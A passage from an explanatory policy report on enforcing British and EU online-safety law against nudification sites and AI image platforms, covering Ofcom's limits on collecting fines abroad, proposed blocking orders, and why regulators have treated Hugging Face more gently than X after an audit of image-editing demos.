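Most of the companies were small services based abroad. Ofcom can send bailiffs to a company with property in Britain, but for a company abroad it has to find the owners and their assets and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some owners had registered their companies in places that require very little disclosure. Nudification sites have good reason to do the same, so the EU's maximum fine of €35 million may deter them less than it deters Google.

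Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. It can do this only while the site is still breaking the rules, so an unpaid fine is not enough. A site that blocks British visitors is no longer breaking the rules, even though it could let them back in the following week. Griffiths suggests allowing Ofcom to seek an order over an unpaid fine alone, and before a site reopens to British visitors. He also proposes orders that automatically cover copies of a blocked site at new addresses.

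The law can change how platforms behave even when fines go unpaid. A pornography site may block British users to escape Ofcom, and Civitai blocked them before facing any fine. This only partly protects victims in Britain, because someone in another country can still use the site to make pictures of them. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, since they usually have assets in Britain that Ofcom could pursue.

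### Hugging Face

Regulators have treated Hugging Face, which has no public feed full of deepfakes, much more gently than X. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that after AI Forensics published its audit in July 2026, the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and the AI Act. No formal EU case appears to have followed. Hugging Face was not among the four recipients of the requests that the Commission sent on the first day of the ban.

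There are some fair reasons for the difference. Grok produced thousands of sexualised images an hour in public, while AI Forensics recorded about a thousand requests in a week on demos that never returned a picture. The Commission also supervises X directly because X is a designated very large platform, which Hugging Face was not at the start of the year. For services without that designation, the DSA gives the main responsibility to the country where the company has its main European establishment. For Hugging Face, that is probably France, since it has a large office in Paris.

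The AI Act divides the responsibility further. People who create individual demos are the most likely to count as providers. They live in many countries and most of them built on someone else's model, so their cases would go to national authorities. The AI Office would have a clear role only if a demo's creator had also developed the model, or if Hugging Face became a very large platform. Officials in any of these offices could reasonably believe that another office was mainly responsible.

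But the small number of requests in the audit is a weak reason to wait, because AI Forensics ran only a few demos of its own and could not see the traffic on anyone else's. Hugging Face can probably see how often people use each image-editing Space, and it knows how many it has removed. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how many it had removed, but her letter does not have the force of an order from the French regulator, which could demand both figures.

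Enforcement could start with the average number of people in the EU who use a platform each month, which the DSA already requires online platforms to publish every six months. Hugging Face would calculate its own figure, but if that figure reached 45 million, the Commission could designate it as a very large online platform.
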